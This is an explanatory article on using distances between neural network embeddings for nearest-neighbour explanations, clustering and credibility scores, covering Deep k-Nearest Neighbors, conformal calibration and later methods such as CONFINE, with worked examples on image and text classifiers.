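# Using distances between a neural network's embeddings to explain its predictions, group its inputs and judge how it generalises

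## What an embedding is and how closeness is measured

A neural network classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or sentences, into a fixed set of classes. It learns from training examples, which are inputs paired with their correct class, called a label. To classify an input, the network first turns it into long lists of numbers. Each list is called an embedding, or representation, of the input. Inputs that the network processes in similar ways tend to have similar embeddings, so the distance between two embeddings roughly measures how similarly the network processes the two inputs.

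Researchers use distances between embeddings to find the training examples nearest to a new input, and offer those examples as an explanation of the network's prediction. They also use these distances to group inputs without labels and to estimate how well a network will perform on classes or datasets it wasn't trained on.

### From an input to class scores

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, describe a deep neural network as a composition of functions, which are its layers. The first layer takes the input itself, which for an image is the brightness or colour of every pixel. Each later layer takes the output of the layer before it. For a network with three layers:

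f(x) = f₃(f₂(f₁(x)))

A layer consists of neurons, small units that each compute one number. A neuron usually multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. A layer of 512 neurons therefore outputs 512 numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space, the layer's embedding space. Some embedding spaces have far more dimensions. The first layers of the image classifiers that Papernot and McDaniel worked with output tens of thousands of numbers.

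An input has one embedding per layer, so "the embedding" is ambiguous until somebody names the layer. Most often people mean the last hidden layer, the one just before the layer that outputs the class scores. Write h for the embedding there. The score of class j is then

zⱼ = wⱼ · h + bⱼ

where wⱼ is a list of weights as long as h, bⱼ is a constant, and the dot is an instruction to multiply matching entries and add the results. The network predicts the class with the highest score. Usually a further step, the softmax, turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

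pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and horse become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The network's weights start as random numbers. During training, the network computes its output for a labelled example in a forward pass. A loss function compares this output with the label and is high when the correct class got a low probability. In the backward pass, the training algorithm calculates how a small change to each weight in every layer would affect the loss, then shifts the weight in the direction that lowers it. The algorithm repeats these steps many times over the training examples to produce the finished network.

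### Why training brings a class together

Classes gather as a by-product of this procedure, which makes no explicit use of distance. When the example is a photograph of a cat, the loss falls if the cat score rises relative to the others, and that score is a weighted sum of the entries of h. The algorithm therefore adjusts both the last layer's weights and the earlier layers, moving h in a direction that raises the cat score. This direction is much the same for every cat photograph, so the photographs end up near one another at the last hidden layer even if their pixels have little in common. The effect on early layers is less direct, and they tend to pick up shapes and colours, which a cat may share with a cushion.

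Pushed far enough, the process leads to neural collapse, which appears late in training, after the network has stopped making errors on its training examples but while the loss is still falling. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) documents it with a ratio that compares the spread of embeddings within each class to the spread between the class averages. This ratio falls as training goes on. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) restates the finding that, in the limit, the network picks the class whose average embedding is nearest to the input's embedding.

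According to *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022), real networks mostly do not reach that limit, although their deepest embeddings usually vary less within a class than those of intermediate layers. The finding covers only training examples from the classes on which the network trained, so it guarantees nothing about a photograph of an animal outside those classes.

### Three measures that can disagree

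Take two embeddings a and b with n entries each. The Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between the two points:

‖a − b‖ = √((a₁ − b₁)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²)

The dot product is the same multiply-and-add operation that produces the class scores:

a · b = a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ

Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both embeddings, where the length ‖a‖ is the distance of a from the origin:

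cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, a and b. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, whatever their lengths. Embeddings are close when their Euclidean distance is small, or when their dot product or cosine similarity is large.

These three measures can rank the same examples differently. Suppose an input has the embedding (3, 4), of length 5, and we compare it with three stored examples whose embeddings are (4, 3), (6, 8) and (20, 0), with lengths 5, 10 and 20.

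| Stored example | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41 | 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96 | 12 + 12 = 24 |
| (6, 8) | √(3² + 4²) = 5 | 50 / (5 × 10) = 1 | 18 + 32 = 50 |
| (20, 0) | √(17² + 4²) ≈ 17.46 | 60 / (5 × 20) = 0.6 | 60 + 0 = 60 |

Euclidean distance picks (4, 3). Cosine similarity picks (6, 8), which is the query stretched to twice its length. The dot product picks (20, 0), the worst match by both of the other measures, simply because it is so long. An identity shows where the disagreement comes from:

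‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2(a · b)

If all embeddings have length 1, the right-hand side becomes 2 − 2cos(a, b), and the three measures rank the examples identically. Many systems rescale their embeddings to length 1 for this reason. In the example, (4, 3) becomes (0.8, 0.6), (20, 0) becomes (1, 0), and both the query and (6, 8) become (0.6, 0.8), so every measure now picks (6, 8). But rescaling discards information, because the class scores depend on the length of h as well as its direction. An embedding twice as long can produce a much more confident prediction.

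### Votes and clusters

The nearest neighbours of an input are the k stored examples whose embeddings are closest to its own. A nearest-neighbour classifier computes the distance from the input to every stored example and gives the input the most common label among the k closest. With two classes, an odd k prevents ties. Suppose the five closest examples to a photograph are, nearest first, a dog, a cat, a cat, a dog and a cat. The classifier labels the photograph dog with k = 1, cat with k = 3 (by two votes to one) and cat with k = 5 (by three to two). A small k lets one unusual or mislabelled example decide the label, while a large k includes examples that have little in common with the input.

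Without labels there is nothing to vote on, but distances can still sort the inputs into groups. The standard method is k-means, where k stands for the number of groups and has nothing to do with the number of neighbours:

1. Choose k starting points as cluster centres, often at random.
2. Assign every embedding to the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of the embeddings assigned to it.
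4. Repeat the second and third steps until no embedding changes group.

Suppose the one-dimensional embeddings are 1, 2, 9 and 10, and the starting centres are 1 and 2. The first round puts 1 in one group and the other three embeddings in the second, which moves the second centre to 7. Now 2 is closer to the first centre, so it joins the first group. The centres move to 1.5 and 9.5, and the groups stay at {1, 2} and {9, 10}. When groups are less clearly separated, different starting centres can lead to different results. The method also always returns k groups, whether or not the data contain that many.

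The results of these tools depend on which layer, distance measure, value of k and stored examples the user chooses. The layer can change how accurate a vote is. The measure matters for the reasons just given, and also because in spaces of many dimensions all stored examples can lie at nearly the same Euclidean distance from the input. If nine tenths of the stored examples are cats, cats will appear in many neighbourhoods simply because there are so many of them. An input of a kind that the store lacks will still get k nearest neighbours, however far away they are.

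### From a statistical rule to an explanation

The neighbour vote comes from statistics. In *Discriminatory Analysis*, Fix and Hodges (1951) asked how to assign an observation to one of two populations without knowing anything about the shape of either. The common method at the time, the linear discriminant function, assumed that both populations followed normal distributions with the same covariance. Fix and Hodges suggested taking a region around the observation just big enough to hold k points from the two samples combined, and counting how many came from each. Their second report under the same title (Fix and Hodges, 1952) gave the rule its familiar form of a majority among the k nearest. They compared using a single neighbour to a doctor recalling an earlier patient with similar symptoms.

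They also calculated how much accuracy is lost by using such a simple method. With unlimited data from two normal populations whose averages lie two standard deviations apart, the linear discriminant function errs 15.9% of the time, the lowest rate any method can achieve, while the single nearest neighbour errs 22.5% of the time. Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*, later proved more generally that, with unlimited data, the error of the single nearest neighbour is at most twice the lowest error any rule could reach.

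Because real samples are finite, the choice of distance matters a great deal. Fix and Hodges gave an extreme case in which two populations differ only in their first measurement, but the statistician computes distance using only the second. The rule then does no better than a coin toss. They concluded that their method assumes little about the populations but relies heavily on the statistician to judge which measurements matter.

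A trained network can replace part of that judgement, since training has already adjusted its layers to whatever helps tell the classes apart. With medicine in mind, Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues (1999), in *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods*, proposed using the trained model itself as the distance metric to find the training cases most similar to the one being explained. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, describe how this worked with a network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. For a new patient, the method computed the Euclidean distance between the patient's hidden-layer values and those of every training patient, then returned the closest. This is a similarity-based explanation, which supports a prediction by showing training examples similar to the input.

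The 1999 paper was mainly a proposal. Keane and Kenny point out that it reports no detailed results or user trials. In the same year, a group at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology published a related idea, but measured similarity on the original inputs. One of their schemes weighted each input feature in the search for similar cases by setting it to zero, recording how much the network's prediction changed, and averaging the change over the training set.

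### Closeness is not cause

Keane and Kenny illustrate the appeal of the approach with a network that misclassifies a handwritten 6 as a 0. The nearest training images are labelled 0 but look like a 6. The search shows that the network represents these images and the new one alike at one layer. They may also have caused the mistake, but the search doesn't establish that. If an image the network never trained on were added to the set being searched, it could be the nearest neighbour, yet it cannot have influenced the prediction because it had no part in setting the weights. A neighbour that was used in training may have had hardly any influence either.

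Closeness can also mislead about which features of the embedding the network used. Suppose the score of the predicted class depends only on the first entry of the embedding, with a weight of 1, and the input has the embedding (3, 4). A stored example at (5, 4) is only 2 away but scores 5, while the input scores 3. Another at (3, 10) is 6 away but has the same score as the input. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021) describes a remedy in which each entry is multiplied by its weight for the predicted class before distance is measured. The second example is then at distance 0, and the first is still at distance 2. This brings the comparison closer to the computation that produced the score, but it doesn't show which training examples determined the weights.

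Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. A row of similar-looking training images is very often plausible. Checking whether it is faithful takes a separate test, and the most direct one is to remove those images from the training data, retrain the network and see if the prediction changes. Retraining takes a lot of compute. Influence functions are one attempt to avoid it, by estimating the effect of removing a training example.

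## Checking an image classifier's prediction against its training examples, layer by layer

Deep k-Nearest Neighbors (DkNN) finds the training examples nearest to an input at every layer of a trained network and uses their labels to judge how well the training data support a prediction. Papernot and McDaniel proposed it because softmax probabilities are a poor guide to whether a prediction deserves trust. The softmax divides a total probability of 1 among the classes in the training data, so a digit classifier outputs a digit even for a picture of a letter. An even split between two classes is also hard to interpret, because it can occur both when the image is ambiguous and when it resembles nothing in the training data.

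They argue for searching every layer using the example of a network that misclassifies a photograph of a cat as a dog. Some layer between the pixels and the output must have moved the photograph away from the cats and towards the dogs. At the last hidden layer, its nearest training examples may all be dogs, which makes the mistake look well supported, but at earlier layers they may still be cats.

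This assumes that the photograph starts out near other cats, which is often false in raw pixels. In *CONFINE*, Huang, Lala and Jha (2024) tested a classifier that uses only the single nearest image in raw pixels. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, it labelled 40.5% of images correctly, compared with 93.9% for a neural network. Neighbours at early layers will therefore often disagree with a correct prediction, so DkNN needs a way to tell ordinary disagreement from a warning sign.

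### Counting the neighbours that disagree

DkNN leaves the network's weights alone, so it works with a network that somebody has already trained. The search has four steps:

1. Run every training example through the network and store its embedding at each layer, along with its label.
2. Run the new input through the network and record its embedding at each layer.
3. At each layer, find the k stored examples whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to that of the new input.
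4. Collect the labels of these neighbours.

Comparing the new input with every stored embedding would be slow, so Papernot and McDaniel use locality-sensitive hashing, a way of sorting embeddings into buckets that usually puts similar ones together. They search only the buckets the new input falls into, and may occasionally miss a true neighbour. The embeddings still take a lot of storage. If an early layer outputs 20,000 numbers per image, a training set of 60,000 images requires storing 1.2 billion numbers for that layer alone.

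The next step is to score each possible label by how badly it fits the neighbours. The nonconformity of input x with label j is the number of neighbours, over all layers, whose label is not j:

α(x, j) = Σ (neighbours at layer λ whose label is not j), summed over all layers λ

Take a network with three layers, k = 5 and a photograph that might show a cat or a dog. The search returns 15 neighbours:

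| Layer | Cats | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 4 |

The label cat has a nonconformity of 4 because four neighbours are dogs. The label dog has a nonconformity of 11. A training image that is a neighbour at two layers counts twice. All layers have equal weight, so the three dogs at the first layer count as much as three at the last would.

### Turning the count into a p-value

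Four mismatches out of 15 might be normal for this network or very unusual. To find out, DkNN uses a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples from the same source as the training data that played no part in training. DkNN searches for the neighbours of each calibration example and computes its nonconformity with its own, true label. Suppose there are ten calibration examples with these scores:

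0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 6, 12

Most of the examples are among neighbours of their own class. The example with a score of 12 isn't, perhaps because it is an odd photograph or has the wrong label.

The empirical p-value of a candidate label is the share of calibration scores that are at least as high as the label's own score. If A is the list of calibration scores and |A| is its length:

pⱼ(x) = (number of scores in A that are ≥ α(x, j)) / |A|

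Three calibration scores are 4 or more (5, 6 and 12), so the p-value for cat is 3/10 = 0.3. Only one is 11 or more, so the p-value for dog is 0.1. The label horse would have a nonconformity of 15 and a p-value of 0.

DkNN then returns three things:

- The prediction is the label with the highest p-value, here cat.
- The credibility is that highest p-value, here 0.3.
- The confidence is 1 minus the second-highest p-value, here 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

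The prediction comes from the neighbours and can differ from the network's own. It is in effect a vote over all layers, because the label with the most neighbours always has the lowest nonconformity and so the highest p-value, apart from ties. Calibration determines how much to trust the winning label.

This procedure is a form of conformal prediction, a statistical framework for attaching error rates to a classifier's output. The original form would require retraining the network for every new input, so DkNN uses the inductive form, in which one calibration set serves all inputs. Conformal prediction can also return the set of all labels whose p-values exceed a chosen error rate ε. In the example, ε = 0.2 gives the set {cat} and ε = 0.05 gives {cat, dog}. The set is guaranteed to contain the true label with a probability of at least 1 − ε, provided the calibration examples and the new input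 are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely.

For the guarantee to hold exactly, the formula needs a small correction that DkNN leaves out. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (Vellore and Jha, 2026) gives the standard version, which adds 1 to both the count and the number of calibration scores. Cat then gets 4/11 ≈ 0.36, dog 2/11 ≈ 0.18 and horse 1/11 ≈ 0.09. A new input from the same source can be stranger than all ten calibration examples, so a p-value of 0 is too low. With hundreds of calibration examples, the correction makes almost no difference.

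A picture of a letter isn't exchangeable with a calibration set of digits, so the guarantee doesn't cover the inputs for which a warning would be most useful. Only experiments can show whether credibility drops for such inputs.

### Why high confidence can go with low credibility

Credibility measures how well the predicted label fits, and confidence measures how badly the second-best label fits. Suppose the 15 neighbours had been five cats, five dogs and five horses. Each label would have a nonconformity of 10 and a p-value of 0.1. The credibility of 0.1 would be a sensible warning, but the confidence would still be 0.9, even though all three labels fit equally well.

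The confidence in this example cannot fall below 0.9. The runner-up class can have at most seven of the 15 neighbours, so its nonconformity is at least 8, and only one calibration score is that high. Confidence is always high when few calibration examples have labels that differ from those of more than half their neighbours, which is normal for an accurate network. Papernot and McDaniel found high confidence on a large majority of their inputs and concentrated on credibility.

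Neither number is the probability that the prediction is right. A p-value of 0.1 for dog means that one calibration example in ten fits its own label as badly as this photograph fits dog, not that the animal has a 10% chance of being a dog.

### Digits, house numbers and traffic signs

Papernot and McDaniel tested DkNN on three image datasets. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, and SVHN contains colour photographs of house numbers from Google Street View. Both have ten classes, one for each digit. GTSRB contains photographs of traffic signs in 43 classes. For each dataset they used a convolutional network, a common design for images, and set k to 75. They took the calibration examples from the test data, 750 each for MNIST and SVHN and 850 for GTSRB, and left them out of the evaluation.

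| Dataset | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of DkNN |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| SVHN | 90.6% | 90.9% |
| GTSRB | 93.4% | 93.6% |

Replacing the network's class scores with a neighbour vote barely reduced accuracy on these three tasks. They are fairly easy by the standards of image classification, and the networks are small.

They also wanted credibility to track accuracy, so that high-credibility predictions are almost always right and low-credibility ones almost always wrong. To check this, they sorted the test images into bins by credibility and computed the accuracy in each bin. They acknowledge that the softmax at first looked better by this measure, but point out that it gave nearly all test images a score above 0.8, whereas credibility spread over the whole range on a harder dataset such as SVHN.

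A later replication shows that low credibility is weak evidence of a mistake. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, rebuilt DkNN for MNIST with the same k and network design, and it classified 98.83% of the ordinary test images correctly. When they rejected every prediction with a credibility below 0.1, accuracy fell to 91.15%, so the cut-off had rejected correct predictions for 7.68% of the images. Only 1.17% of the images had wrong predictions before the cut-off, so at least six in seven of the rejected predictions were correct.

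Credibility is a p-value that ranks an image against the calibration set. Some images have to rank lowest, so up to about a tenth of ordinary images can have a credibility of 0.1 or less even if the classifier is excellent. A low value means an image is unusual for its class, and on a dataset where the network rarely errs, most of the unusual images are still classified correctly.

Papernot and McDaniel also found labelling errors by searching for test images where DkNN gave high credibility to a label other than the one in the dataset. These included a 4 labelled 9 in MNIST and a 5 labelled 1 in SVHN. Other images were ambiguous, such as a digit that the writer had probably started as a 5 and corrected to a 0. Two SVHN images had the label of a partly visible digit at the left edge instead of the one in the centre. The search found no mislabelled images in GTSRB. The paper shows only a selection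 of the images, so readers can see that the search can find labelling errors but not how many false alarms a person would have to check.

Checking labels against neighbours has since become its own line of research. *Efficient, Validation-Free Intrinsic Quality Estimation for Large-Scale Face Recognition Datasets* (2026) cites DkNN as an early example and uses agreement between neighbours as a sign that a face dataset's labels are coherent.

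### Images from outside the training data

Papernot and McDaniel then fed the networks images that their training gave them no basis for classifying. The MNIST network received images from NotMNIST, a dataset of the letters A to J in computer fonts, and the SVHN network received CIFAR-10 photographs. Both networks also received their own test images rotated by 45 degrees, which is enough to cause errors in a network trained without rotated examples.

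| Network | Input | Mean DkNN credibility | Mean softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | NotMNIST letters | 6% | 33% |
| MNIST | Rotated digits | 9% | 31% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 photographs | 15% | 52% |
| SVHN | Rotated house numbers | 18% | 33% |

Credibility is lower than the softmax score in every row, as it should be, but it is also lower on ordinary images. In Sitawarin and Wagner's replication, mean credibility fell sharply, from 66% on ordinary MNIST digits to 6% on letters, but the softmax score also fell a long way, from above 80% on most ordinary digits to 33%. To decide which method is better at detecting unfamiliar images, we would need to know how much each method's values for familiar and unfamiliar images overlap, which averages can't show. The gap between the methods looks more convincing for the SVHN network on CIFAR-10, where the softmax score still averaged 52% on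 pictures of animals and vehicles.

The count of labels also ignores how far away the neighbours are. If all of an image's neighbours share a label, DkNN gives the image as much credibility as a typical digit, even if those neighbours are very distant. The low averages suggest that this was uncommon in these four tests, presumably because the neighbours of an unfamiliar image tended to have mixed labels, but the method doesn't prevent it. Scores that use the distances themselves avoid the problem, and other researchers have used such scores to predict errors on entire unfamiliar datasets.

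Papernot and McDaniel also claimed that DkNN offers some protection against images altered slightly to cause a misclassification, because it either recovers the true label or gives low credibility. In a stronger test by Sitawarin and Wagner, its accuracy on MNIST fell to 17.44%, and 28% of the altered images still passed a credibility cut-off of 0.1.

### A football classified as a basketball

The best-known example in the paper is its explanation of one mistake by a ResNet, a widely used type of image classifier. The network had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and it gave the label "basketball" to a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football. Two other researchers, Stock and Cissé, had found the mistake and discussed it as a possible case of bias related to skin colour.

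Papernot and McDaniel also looked up the ten training images in the predicted class that were nearest to the same photograph. They used only the last hidden layer and did not calculate a credibility score. The neighbours showed seven black and three white basketball players, both men and women. In many of the images, the ball was in the air near the top, as in the photograph of Obama, and was similar in colour to the football in his photograph.

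When they then cropped the photograph to remove the football, the prediction changed to racket, and the ten nearest images in that class all showed white tennis players. Like the photograph, these images had a green background and showed someone dressed in white with a hand in the air. Papernot and McDaniel concluded that the ball, as well as skin colour, had contributed to the basketball prediction, and said that this need not contradict the earlier finding of bias.

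The neighbours make this explanation plausible but are weak evidence for it. The search covered only images of the predicted class, so it would have returned basketball pictures whatever had caused the prediction, and most basketball pictures presumably contain a ball. The seven black players are hard to interpret for the same reason. If seven in ten ImageNet photographs of basketball show black players, the neighbours are typical of their class. Comparing the neighbours with ten random images from the class would help show whether flying balls or black players are more common among the neighbours.

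The neighbours also share several features with the photograph, including the ball, the raised arm, the clothing and often the skin colour. Closeness alone can't show which of these features mattered for the class score.

Cropping is better evidence, because it tests how changing the input affects the output. The cropped photograph shows the same man, so his skin colour wasn't sufficient to produce the label "basketball". It may still have been necessary, because the experiment didn't test whether the network would have given a different label to a white man throwing the same football. Cropping removed the ball but also changed the framing, and the experiment used only one photograph.

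One could separate the possible causes by making two edited copies of each of many photographs, one with only the ball covered and one with only the skin tone changed. Papernot and McDaniel suggest reducing bias by removing ambiguous training images or adding new images, but leave that to future work.

### How later methods changed the search

The main practical objection to DkNN is the memory and computation needed to store and search the representations from every layer. When Huang and colleagues ran it on six datasets, it ran out of memory on five. On the sixth, for diagnosing COVID-19 from wearable sensors, its accuracy was 96.41%, compared with 98.07% for the network itself. Papernot and McDaniel reported a negligible loss of accuracy, but this result shows that the loss can be larger.

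CONFINE, the method that Huang and colleagues propose instead, keeps the calibration set but searches a single layer. It also replaces the count of labels with distances. The nonconformity of a candidate label is now a ratio:

α(x, j) = (average distance to the k nearest examples with label j) / (average distance to the k nearest examples with any other label)

Distance here means 1 minus the cosine similarity. A ratio well below 1 means the input lies much closer to examples of class j than to examples of any other class. Two of the paper's examples, from a dataset of tissue images from patients with colorectal cancer called PathMNIST, show how to read the result. One image of fatty tissue lay about 0.03 from its nearest neighbours of the same class and more than 0.2 from those of other classes, so the ratio was below 0.15. The prediction was correct, with a credibility of 0.773. An image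 of the connective tissue around a tumour had neighbours of the same class and of other classes at distances of 0.12 to 0.17. CONFINE misclassified it, but with a credibility of only 0.045.

On PathMNIST, CONFINE raised accuracy from 90.65% to 94.22%. The second figure is probably somewhat too high, because Huang and colleagues report results for the settings that gave the highest accuracy on the test data.

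Two methods from 2026 use simpler versions of these scores. One of them, *NObSP*, defines neighbourhood class purity as the share of an input's neighbours that have the predicted label, and treats high softmax confidence with low purity as a sign of overconfidence. In the example with 15 neighbours, the purity for cat would be 11/15 ≈ 0.73. *NObSP* has no calibration set, so the user has to decide whether 0.73 is low.

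*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) deals with the opposite case, in which the label looks right but the input is far away. The method computes a vector for each image and measures its distance to the 100th nearest training vector of the predicted class. It converts this distance to a value between 0 and 1 based on how many correctly classified validation images lie at least as near to their own class, then combines the result with the softmax probability. An image with unanimous but distant neighbours gets a low score. The conversion resembles a conformal p-value, but it lacks the usual guarantee because it uses only correctly classified images. Vellore and Jha explain that this filtering of the calibration set breaks exchangeability, since new inputs will include some that the network gets wrong.

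A method that searches only one layer requires someone to choose that layer. Huang and colleagues found that the layer just before the class scores usually worked best. Vellore and Jha adapted CONFINE to language models that classify text, and found that early and middle layers often did better in two small models, BERT-tiny and BERT-small. They chose the layer separately for each model and task. Even so, with a larger model, RoBERTa-base, their method reduced accuracy on a reading-comprehension task called MultiRC from 74.7% to 43.0%. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) had applied DkNN to text much earlier, using its neighbour agreement in place of the network's own confidence.

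Research on detecting unfamiliar inputs has returned to using several layers. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) found that adding selected intermediate layers improved detection by up to 10% on benchmarks where the unfamiliar images were very different from the familiar ones, and by over 7% where they were similar. In *Prototype Fusion*, Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues (2026) report that combining layers beats using the last hidden layer alone by up to 4.41% on a standard measure of how well a score separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Both sets of figures are best cases. They support Papernot and McDaniel's idea that earlier layers hold information the last one lacks, but not the practice of giving every layer equal weight.

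### When the promised error rate fails

Conformal methods have also come to offer more explicit guarantees. *DANCE* (2026) uses calibration examples to choose the number of neighbours. For each example, it finds the rank of the nearest neighbour that has the true label. Suppose these ranks are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 6 and 20, and the user accepts an error rate of 20%. Since 0.8 × (10 + 1) = 8.8, which rounds up to 9, the method uses the ninth-smallest rank, 6. For a new input, it then returns every label that occurs among the six nearest neighbours. This set contains the true label at least 80% of the time if the new input is exchangeable with the calibration examples.

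That condition can fail in ordinary use. The test images in PathMNIST come from different patients than the training images, and the sets that CONFINE produced from the layer before the class scores contained the true label less often than guaranteed. When Huang and colleagues pooled all the images and split them at random, so that the same patients could appear in both the training and test images, the guarantee held. The first result is the relevant one for a hospital, which would use such a system on new patients.

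The guaranteed rate is also an average over all inputs, so it can hide poor results on a particular class. On CIFAR-10, only four of the ten classes reached the guaranteed rate. Vellore and Jha found a more extreme case with BoolQ, a dataset of questions with true or false answers. BERT-tiny labelled 906 of the 1,237 false examples as true, yet the overall rate was nearly right because the prediction sets for true examples contained the correct answer more often than the guarantee required.

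One remedy is to calibrate each class separately, so that the p-value for "false" depends only on calibration examples whose answer is "false". This brought all ten CIFAR-10 classes up to the promised rate. On BoolQ it helped but still fell short of that rate, and Vellore and Jha trace the failure to the embeddings, which put "true" and "false" examples too close together. They call the displayed neighbours a "plausibility/consistency diagnostic, not a causal explanation".

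## Tracing a text classifier's errors to similar training sentences

Text classifiers also turn their inputs into embeddings, so researchers can look up similar training sentences much as they look up similar photographs. Much of this work uses natural language inference, in which the classifier takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies the hypothesis as following from the premise (entailment), conflicting with it (contradiction) or possibly true or false (neutral). Given the premise "A girl is playing a violin on a stage", the hypothesis "A girl is making music" is an entailment, "The girl is asleep" is a contradiction and "The girl is nervous" is neutral.

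SNLI, a widely used dataset for the task, has about 550,000 training pairs, and its premises are photo captions. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis does much better than one that always picks the most common label, because the hypothesis often contains clues to the label. Contradictions, for example, often contain a negation or a word like "sleeping". Such a pattern is a spurious association, because it predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with it. A classifier that relies on the pattern will fail on sentences where it suggests the wrong label.

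### A vote weighted by distance

Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, used neighbours to look for such patterns in two language models, BERT and RoBERTa. Both models had already learned from large amounts of text, and the researchers fine-tuned them, which means that they trained them further on natural language inference. Their method has five steps:

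1. Store the last-layer embedding of every training pair. The model produces an embedding for each word, and the method uses the one for a marker at the start of the text.
2. Normalise the embeddings. From each entry, subtract the entry's average over the training set, then divide by its standard deviation. This stops entries with a wide range from dominating the distance.
3. Normalise the embedding of the new pair in the same way, and find its k nearest neighbours by squared Euclidean distance.
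4. Give each neighbour a weight that shrinks with distance, and add up the weights for each label.
5. Use the label with the most weight if the model's own highest probability is at or below a threshold. Otherwise keep the model's prediction.

The weights come from a softmax over negative distances. If dᵢ is the squared distance to neighbour i, its weight is

wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ / T) / (exp(−d₁ / T) + … + exp(−dₖ / T))

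where T is a constant called the temperature. Suppose three neighbours have squared distances of 1, 2 and 3, and T is 1. The three exponentials are about 0.368, 0.135 and 0.050, which add up to 0.553, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the nearest neighbour is a contradiction and the other two are entailments, contradiction wins by 0.67 to 0.33, although a simple majority vote would have gone the other way. A higher temperature evens out the weights. At T = 10 they are about 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, and entailment wins.

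Rajani and colleagues chose k, T and the threshold using separate validation data. They tested the method on SNLI and on three harder sets of sentence pairs. One adds SNLI pairs that people had edited to change the label. ANLI consists of pairs that people wrote to fool the best model available at the time. HANS contains pairs whose sentences share most of their words but often differ in meaning, such as "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge". For HANS, they used models fine-tuned on ANLI.

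| Test data | BERT | BERT with vote | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, original | 75.7% | 75.8% | 82.8% | 82.8% |
| SNLI, with edited pairs | 70.5% | 71.0% | 76.8% | 77.3% |
| ANLI | 47.2% | 48.5% | 44.4% | 47.9% |
| HANS | 52.4% | 52.4% | 59.3% | 59.6% |

On the edited SNLI pairs, the gain is half a percentage point, or ten of the 2,000 test pairs. RoBERTa's gain on ANLI is larger, at about 112 of 3,200 pairs. Rajani and colleagues describe the gains on both datasets as big. On HANS, the vote raised BERT's accuracy on the hardest group of non-entailed pairs from 18.2% to 24.6%. BERT's overall accuracy didn't change, so the vote must have lost about as many correct answers elsewhere.

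The neighbour vote replaced the model's prediction only when the model's highest probability was at or below a threshold. The threshold was about 0.95 on ANLI and 0.40 for RoBERTa on the edited SNLI pairs. With three labels, the highest probability is always at least a third, so the vote can rarely have decided RoBERTa's predictions on those pairs. *Label Distribution Learning-Enhanced Dual-KNN for Text Classification* (2025) reported similarly modest gains of 0.12 to 1.25 points from adding neighbour votes to a BERT-based classifier.

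### Colour words and the word "not"

The neighbours were more useful for investigating errors. One premise describes a man in a white and an orange shirt jumping into the air. The hypothesis "A man's feet are not touching the ground" follows from it, but BERT labelled the pair a contradiction. Its four nearest training pairs were all contradictions. They described unrelated events, including a boxing match and a woman out with her dogs. However, all four premises mentioned purple clothing, and most of the pairs also mentioned black. Rajani and colleagues suspected that BERT had learned to associate colour words with contradiction.

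Rajani and colleagues checked this with LIME, which varies the words of an input and estimates how much each one affects the prediction. Colour words were among those with the largest effect. This is better evidence than the neighbours alone, which could share colour words simply because captions of photographs often mention colours. When the same model correctly labelled a different pair neutral, two of its four nearest training pairs also mentioned black clothing, and both were neutral. Rajani and colleagues don't report how often colour words occur with each label, so it's unclear how far the association extends beyond this example.

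*An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues, 2021) compares nearest neighbours with two baselines for another spurious association, the one between shared words and entailment. The researchers fine-tuned BERT on 10,000 pairs from MNLI, another inference dataset, and selected HANS pairs that it had wrongly labelled entailments. Among the ten training pairs nearest to each by Euclidean distance in BERT's embeddings, the average rate of word overlap between premise and hypothesis was 0.57, compared with 0.40 in random training pairs. The rate was 0.41 for neighbours found with the embeddings of a general-purpose sentence model. BERT's neighbours therefore revealed something about this model that a general search for similar sentences would have missed.

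Adding counterfactual training data can break a spurious association. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) describes how people edited SNLI pairs just enough to change the correct label. BERT models fine-tuned on the original pairs lost more than 30 points of accuracy on pairs with an edited premise, and adding the edited pairs to the training data improved performance significantly.

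After Rajani and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the combined data, it labelled the pair about the jumping man correctly, and LIME no longer gave weight to the colours. The four nearest training pairs were now all entailments with negated hypotheses, such as "The people are not standing".

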